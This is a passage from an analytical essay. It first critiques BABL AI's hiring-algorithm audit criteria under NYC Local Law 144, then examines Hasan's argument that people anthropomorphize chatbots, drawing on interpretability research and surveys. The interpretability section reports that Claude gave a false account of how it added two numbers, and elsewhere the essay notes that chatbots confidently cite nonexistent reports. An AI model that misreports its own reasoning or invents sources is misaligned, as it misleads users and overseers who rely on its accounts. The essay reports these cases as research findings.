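BABL AI's criteria require the company to run a significance test and to show how uncertain the ratio is. In this example, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 1.01. The company must also explain any ratio below 0.8. But the criteria set no minimum ratio for passing, so this tool could pass if the auditor accepted the explanation. A pass means the company has examined its tool properly, but a job applicant could easily take it to mean the tool is fair.

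A good impact ratio can also be misleading. Lam and colleagues describe a tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page. As a made-up example, suppose the tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 1. If the first page lists 16 men and 4 women, and recruiters contact only those 20, they contact 16% of the men and 4% of the women. The ratio for being contacted, which is what matters to the applicants, is 0.25. In a criterion audit, the auditor who reads about this problem in the company's risk assessment should alert the colleague who is checking the ratios. This helps only if the company noticed the problem.

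The law's metric for tools that give scores has a similar flaw. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer may interview only the top few candidates, and two groups can be equal at the median and very unequal near the top. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this metric can't reliably detect bias, and showed that it could fail on real recruitment data. BABL AI's criteria use the metric anyway because the law does.

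### Opinion shopping and the firm's own interest

Lam and colleagues admit that almost nothing stops an auditor from attracting clients by making its audits easy to pass. Companies can go "opinion shopping" for the most lenient auditor, and a firm that adopts strict rules on independence risks losing business to one that doesn't. The result can be audit-washing, in which an audit distracts from or even excuses the harms it is supposed to prevent. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they have been subject to regulators and independence rules for much longer.

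Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, calls a related problem the "regress of mistrust". People who don't trust companies rely on auditors, but then someone has to check the auditors, and someone else has to check those checkers. Lam and colleagues hope that publishing the criteria and results will let outsiders judge an audit themselves. This helps somewhat, but the report only has to give the auditor's conclusion on each criterion, not the documents behind it.

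Local Law 144 specifies how to disclose impact ratios but doesn't require anyone to reduce bias, which Lam and colleagues say greatly limits what their audit criteria can achieve. Their criteria go beyond the law by covering governance and risk assessment, but a company that finds these too demanding can hire an auditor who checks only the ratios.

All six authors worked for BABL AI, which sells these audits. Earlier papers had also disclosed the connection. The 2021 paper listed the BABL AI affiliation, and the 2022 paper said that its examples drew on work for clients. In the 2024 paper, the six state that they work for a for-profit business that has used the framework since 2022, and that they have a business interest in audits being widely adopted. They also say that their discussion leaves out some points of view, such as those of regulators and the public.

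By 2024 the firm was providing audits and advice, and its website offered a certificate course for algorithm auditors. The paper calls for standardized training and cites this course as one of three examples, so the firm could also benefit from that recommendation. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and several of the paper's admissions count against the firm's own product. The authors also have practical experience uncommon in this field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing how AI systems interact with other systems and their surroundings, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

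### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 for the law's first six months. The other employers may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, so the low number doesn't show that they were breaking it. Lucas Wright and colleagues, who searched for audits in an earlier study, call this situation "null compliance".

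Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single audit can report dozens of ratios, some for very small groups, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues had found, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8.

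A bigger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In the invented example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, all of them women. The tool would have selected between 45 and 95 of 200 women, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

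BABL AI produced 16% of the reports, and some of the criticism concerns its work. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. They don't name the auditor in the text, but the two reports they cite are BABL AI's audits of Eightfold's matching software. They also cite BABL AI's 2024 audit of a HackerRank image analysis system, which used test data instead of records of real candidates and found equal selection rates for every group. They doubt that results like these show anything about how a tool works in practice.

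The absence of published failures doesn't prove that BABL AI is lenient, because a company that expects to fail can fix its tool or abandon the audit before there is anything to publish. But outsiders can't tell whether this happened, which is a problem for a framework meant mainly to provide transparency.

The law also allows auditors to combine data from many employers, which can hide bias. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics had screened all of these applications between 2018 and 2022, using applicants' performance in online games. Overall, its software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. But when the researchers analyzed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black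 applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. They defined adverse impact as a ratio below 0.8 with a statistically significant difference. The positions with adverse impact received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

The study shows that pooled figures can hide serious disparities, but it doesn't show how often this happens in New York, because the data come from before the law took effect and only about 40% of applicants gave their race. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. BABL AI's criteria require a company to justify its choice of data but don't explicitly require separate figures for each position.

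### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

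The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, and so does DLA Piper. Both firms sell services to worried employers, and DCI produced 20% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

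Better enforcement could get more employers to publish audits, but it wouldn't make a tool with a low impact ratio illegal under Local Law 144. Employers may also now have less to fear from federal discrimination law. In 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order against holding employers liable for disparate impact, and Bommasani and colleagues say the order's effect on employment law is still unclear.

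### Whether meeting a standard ensures a good audit

A study of DNA software suggests that an official standard doesn't guarantee a good audit. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, read five public reports by forensic laboratories on software that helps determine whether a suspect's DNA is in a crime-scene sample. They compared the reports with ASB 018, a 2020 standard for testing such software. All five could count as compliant, yet they consistently fell short of the standard's aims. For example, the standard's developers wanted laboratories to find out when the software fails and restrict its use accordingly, but in these reports the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits.

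Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. Laboratories often had only to "address" or "consider" something, which they could do with little or no testing. This can have serious consequences because laboratories cite their compliance to persuade judges to admit the software's results as evidence.

The study covers only five reports and one standard, and the laboratories were testing software for their own use. But some of BABL AI's criteria leave similar room for interpretation. An auditor can easily check whether a company used the right significance test for its sample size, but will find it much harder to decide whether a risk assessment was "sufficiently rigorous" or a cutoff score "appropriate". The "low" and "high" scores of the 2021 framework posed the same difficulty. Lam and colleagues want better training to help auditors make these judgments, but concede that in 2024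 most auditors were still learning on the job.

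## The argument that people anthropomorphize chatbots, 2023 to the present

In 2022 Hasan and colleagues warned that people's misunderstandings of algorithms were a major source of harm. In 2024 he wrote about one that is especially hard to avoid. In *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argues that chatbots like ChatGPT lead even careful people to credit them with an understanding they lack. Hasan had taught the subject for several years in a course on ethics and technology, according to BABL AI. His University of Iowa law school profile lists ethical and epistemological issues in AI among his recent work, but he doesn't appear to have published a follow-up to the essay.

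### When anthropomorphism is a bias

To anthropomorphize something is to ascribe human or personal features to it, and Hasan doesn't think this is always a mistake. A robot may really have a face, and someone who curses a broken dishwasher as if it were malicious is only speaking metaphorically. Hasan calls anthropomorphism biased when it departs systematically from a genuine norm of correctness, such as accuracy or believing what the evidence supports. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased in this sense, while one that is wrong at random is only unreliable.

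Hasan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chatbots produce fluent text that responds to what people write.
2. The natural explanation of such text is that its source understands what the words mean.
3. For today's chatbots there is no good reason to accept that explanation. The real explanation is different and hidden from view.
4. The reasons for doubting the natural explanation are technical and abstract, so few people know them and fewer still keep them in mind.
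5. People are therefore likely to ascribe too much to chatbots, including people who avoid the obvious mistakes.

Hasan describes the pressure to personify chatbots as "rational", because people who conclude from a chatbot's sensible answers that it understands them are making an ordinary inference to the best explanation. Earlier technology such as Siri and Alexa created much less pressure, since anyone who tried to have a conversation with it was soon disappointed.

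Calling the inference rational is in some tension with calling the result a bias. A person who knows nothing about language models and concludes that ChatGPT understands English may be following the evidence. On Hasan's view, that person is wrong about ChatGPT but not unreasonable. The charge of ignoring evidence better fits people who have learned how chatbots work and then forget it in practice.

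### Kareem's mistake

Hasan illustrates this with an imaginary friend, Kareem, who has been playing with ChatGPT and is amazed by it. Kareem doesn't believe that it is conscious or that it understands things as people do. He accepts that experts can explain it without mentioning awareness, but he wants to know how it does what it does.

Kareem might ask ChatGPT itself. When Hasan tried this in June 2023, ChatGPT replied that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training data, "giving the illusion of understanding". Hasan thinks this is a decent start, but it doesn't explain any particular answer, or how ChatGPT can follow a series of detailed instructions as though it understood them. Kareem therefore keeps using words like "know", "interpret" and "understand", which help him write prompts and anticipate errors.

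Kareem would insist that he doesn't mean these words literally, so Hasan asks what he does mean. Kareem may think ChatGPT keeps track of the meaning of his questions, or that it has internal states that work much like understanding but without consciousness. Either would be a literal claim about how the software works, unlike cursing a dishwasher. Both would also be much weaker than the Google engineer's belief that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Hasan thinks discussions of anthropomorphism tend to overlook this middle ground.

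Companies that build chatbots write in much the same way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that its results don't show whether the company's chatbot, Claude, is conscious, but also describes an active pattern inside Claude as a word that is "on its mind". Hasan complains that developers rarely warn readers that such language is controversial.

### Whether language models represent what words mean

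The most disputed step is the claim that understanding doesn't explain what chatbots write. Hasan supports this claim by considering what developers designed chatbots to do. A person answers a question by understanding it. ChatGPT, he says, in effect answers a different question, namely which string of symbols is most likely to come next. He compares it to someone who has memorized the typical sound patterns of a language without understanding any of it.

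This description leaves out part of the training. After a model has learned to predict text, people or other AI systems rate its responses, and developers adjust it to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes this second stage, which ChatGPT had already been through when Hasan wrote. In an example from Anthropic of the effects of this stage, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger. In a model trained only to predict text, internal patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" became active only when the model began its response. After further training, they were active while the model was still processing the user's message.

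A model's training goal doesn't determine how the model achieves it. The best way to predict the next word in a physics textbook might be to represent some physics. Hasan accepts that a model trained on text could develop meaningful internal states, but he thinks it is hasty to assume that any has.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do have such states. They take five conditions from leading philosophical theories of mental representation. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behavior, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, such as evolution or training.

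One of their main examples is a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to reconstruct the position from the model's internal activity, and its error rate was only 1.7%. A probe can pick up information the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to represent a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

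Hasan calls such arguments more careful than most, but has three replies. First, the arguments show that models have representations only if a leading physicalist account of representation is correct, and over 30% of philosophers lean toward rejecting physicalism. Second, a model with representations might still not represent what people mean by the same words. Third, beliefs and intentions have to play fairly stable roles, but models often respond very differently when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

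The point about physicalism is fair but favors neither side, because if physicalism is false, these theories can't settle whether chatbots understand. Instability is a stronger objection, and Goldstein and Levinstein call it "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one asked to play chess wants to win and doesn't care about the poem another is writing. Or the varied answers might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. That would answer the objection, but what a chatbot wrote would then be poor evidence of what it believed. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions.

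### What researchers have found inside the models

Later experiments bear on whether models represent the same things people do. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, and when they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

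The 2026 experiments tested whether one internal pattern could serve several purposes. The researchers asked about the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time replaced the pattern for France with the one for China. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

Hasan had warned that a regular link between an internal feature and a pattern in text is too weak to show that the feature means what the text means. These results are stronger evidence than such a link. He had also suggested that states with "wildly different contents" might explain a model's behavior just as well as states that share our meanings. This is hard to believe of a state that functions as the concept "France" in four different questions. The results also count against Hasan's view that it is a mistake even to say that chatbots simulate understanding, since in these cases something inside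 the model functions rather like a concept. They don't show that Claude has beliefs that stay stable across conversations or any experience of understanding, and they come from Anthropic's research on its own product.

Other results from the same research support Hasan. When the researchers removed the most active patterns of this kind, Claude's success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but it still wrote fluently, so fluency is a poor sign that a model is reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic also examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal process estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anyone who believed this natural explanation would have been wrong about how Claude did the addition.

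The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that people also misdescribe how their own minds work. A false account of a calculation doesn't show that the person or chatbot giving it understands nothing.

Results for one model may not hold for another. The 2025 research found that Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in the Qwen-3 models, whose internal workings anyone can study. When the prompt called for the word "accountant", the largest model they examined closely had internal features for that word, which helped it choose "an" over "a". But even large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes.

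Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that models may also contain states that don't correspond to any human concept. They outline how to look for such states but don't report finding any. They acknowledge that researchers have found substantial overlap with human categories. But most researchers start from a human concept and look for it in the model, which makes overlap easier to find than difference.

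Hasan's claim that the real explanation is hidden now needs qualifying, because researchers can partly explain some individual answers, though ordinary users still don't see these explanations. In 2025, explaining the answer to a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work and captured only a fraction of the computation.

### The errors of May 2024

Hasan also supported his doubts about chatbots' understanding with two mistakes that ChatGPT made in May 2024. In one, it missed the obvious sense of a question about two people called Jake and Yasmin. A friend of Hasan's joked, "Are you saying Jake and Yasmin don't live with themselves?" Hasan thought that even saying ChatGPT had taken the question too literally would give it too much credit. In the other, ChatGPT mishandled instructions that Hasan says a human would have had no trouble following.

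These errors were reasonable evidence that ChatGPT understood ordinary language less reliably than it seemed to. They were weaker evidence that it had no understanding at all, since people also misread questions. We can infer little from them about current models. In the abstract for a February 2026 University of Maryland talk, *Belief and trust in AI*, Levinstein says today's systems can reason with common sense and pass PhD-level exams, but he still asks how far we can meaningfully attribute beliefs and desires to them.

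As performance improves, people feel more pressure to infer that chatbots understand, which is consistent with Hasan's argument. But better performance also removes some of his evidence that the inference is mistaken. His case now depends more on what happens inside the models, where the evidence is mixed.

### Whether experts are uncertain about moral status

Hasan writes that the moral status of current AI isn't "really unclear or uncertain" to most experts. A survey from the same month as his two examples partly supports him. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) questioned 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The means were higher, about 12% and 16%, because some people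 gave much larger estimates.

The survey asked about experience, not moral status, though many people think moral status depends on experience. Publishing AI research also doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness. Both groups were unsure whether anyone could tell if an AI system had experiences. The median researcher put the chance of such a system existing by 2034 at 25%, so opinion may already have shifted.

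*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites experts who deny that current chatbots are conscious and others who find the evidence inconclusive. Only the first group clearly supports Hasan's argument. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that the findings from its experiments don't reveal whether Claude "feels anything at all". Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the experiments, see close parallels between the findings and the way information becomes conscious in people. They also urge caution, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and its sense of self differs from a person's.

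Anthropic isn't neutral, and Hasan points out that large AI companies have strong motives to encourage anthropomorphism. Even so, it is harder to say in 2026 than in 2024 that people who understand these systems consider the question settled.

### How often people anthropomorphize AI

The survey suggests that in 2024 few Americans were confident that AI had experiences. Kareem's kind of anthropomorphism is harder to measure, because people who share it may deny that they are anthropomorphizing.

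Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tried an indirect approach. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___", and collected about 11,800 usable answers. They scored each answer with a language model that estimates whether a human pronoun or "it" would fit better in place of "AI":

score = log(probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

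A score above zero means the human pronouns fit better. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is much more likely than "it is a teacher". Over the period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and the warmth implied by people's metaphors for AI rose by 41%. People who used more human-like metaphors also tended to trust AI more. But the researchers asked people for metaphors, which Hasan doesn't count as biased, so the study doesn't show how many people held literal beliefs like Kareem's.

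In *Anthropomorphizing AI*, Raza and Meghji (2025) had GPT-4 label the titles and descriptions of 1,782 YouTube videos and five people check its labels. They classed 1,141 videos (64%) as anthropomorphizing AI, but only 59 as doing so to a high degree. They had found the videos by searching for phrases such as "chatgpt thinks" and "ai says", so the 64% doesn't measure how common anthropomorphism is on YouTube, let alone among the public.

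A better way to test Hasan's argument would be to ask people who deny that chatbots are conscious what they think chatbots can do, and then check whether those people rely on chatbots too much.

### The risks, and when human-like design is justified

Hasan's main worry is that people will trust chatbots more than they should, in fields such as health, journalism and the military. Chatbots' writing looks trustworthy even when it is wrong, as when they confidently cite reports that don't exist. People may also replace human relationships with chatbots they treat as friends or partners. Others may fear AI because they ascribe malicious intentions to it. Hasan admits that nobody has a good way of measuring how serious these risks are, but he believes they are significant.

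Hasan finds it plausible that people can use a system more easily if they can talk to it naturally, and he accepts that even strongly human-like design may be appropriate where it does enough good, for instance in health or education. He also asks designers and buyers to weigh the risks. Kara, who cites Hasan's essay, mentions a study in which older patients were more likely to keep up an exercise routine when a sociable robot guided them. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, similarly recommend judging human-like features by their function.

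Hasan told BABL AI that to reduce the risks, ordinary people need accessible education about how these systems work and fail, and companies need to communicate more clearly and design products that mislead people less. A simple disclaimer may not be enough. ICLR Blogposts' *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* warns that a chatbot may seem more human when it writes "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions", because it uses the first person and appears to assess itself. The answer Hasan got in June 2023 had both features.

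How much education can achieve also depends on why people anthropomorphize. Hasan treats it largely as a reasonable inference from incomplete information, which better information could correct. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) consider another explanation, that humans may have evolved to detect agents too readily because mistaking rustling leaves for a lion was safer than the reverse. If that is the main cause, people could learn exactly how a chatbot works and still feel that it understands them, just as people still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after learning about it.
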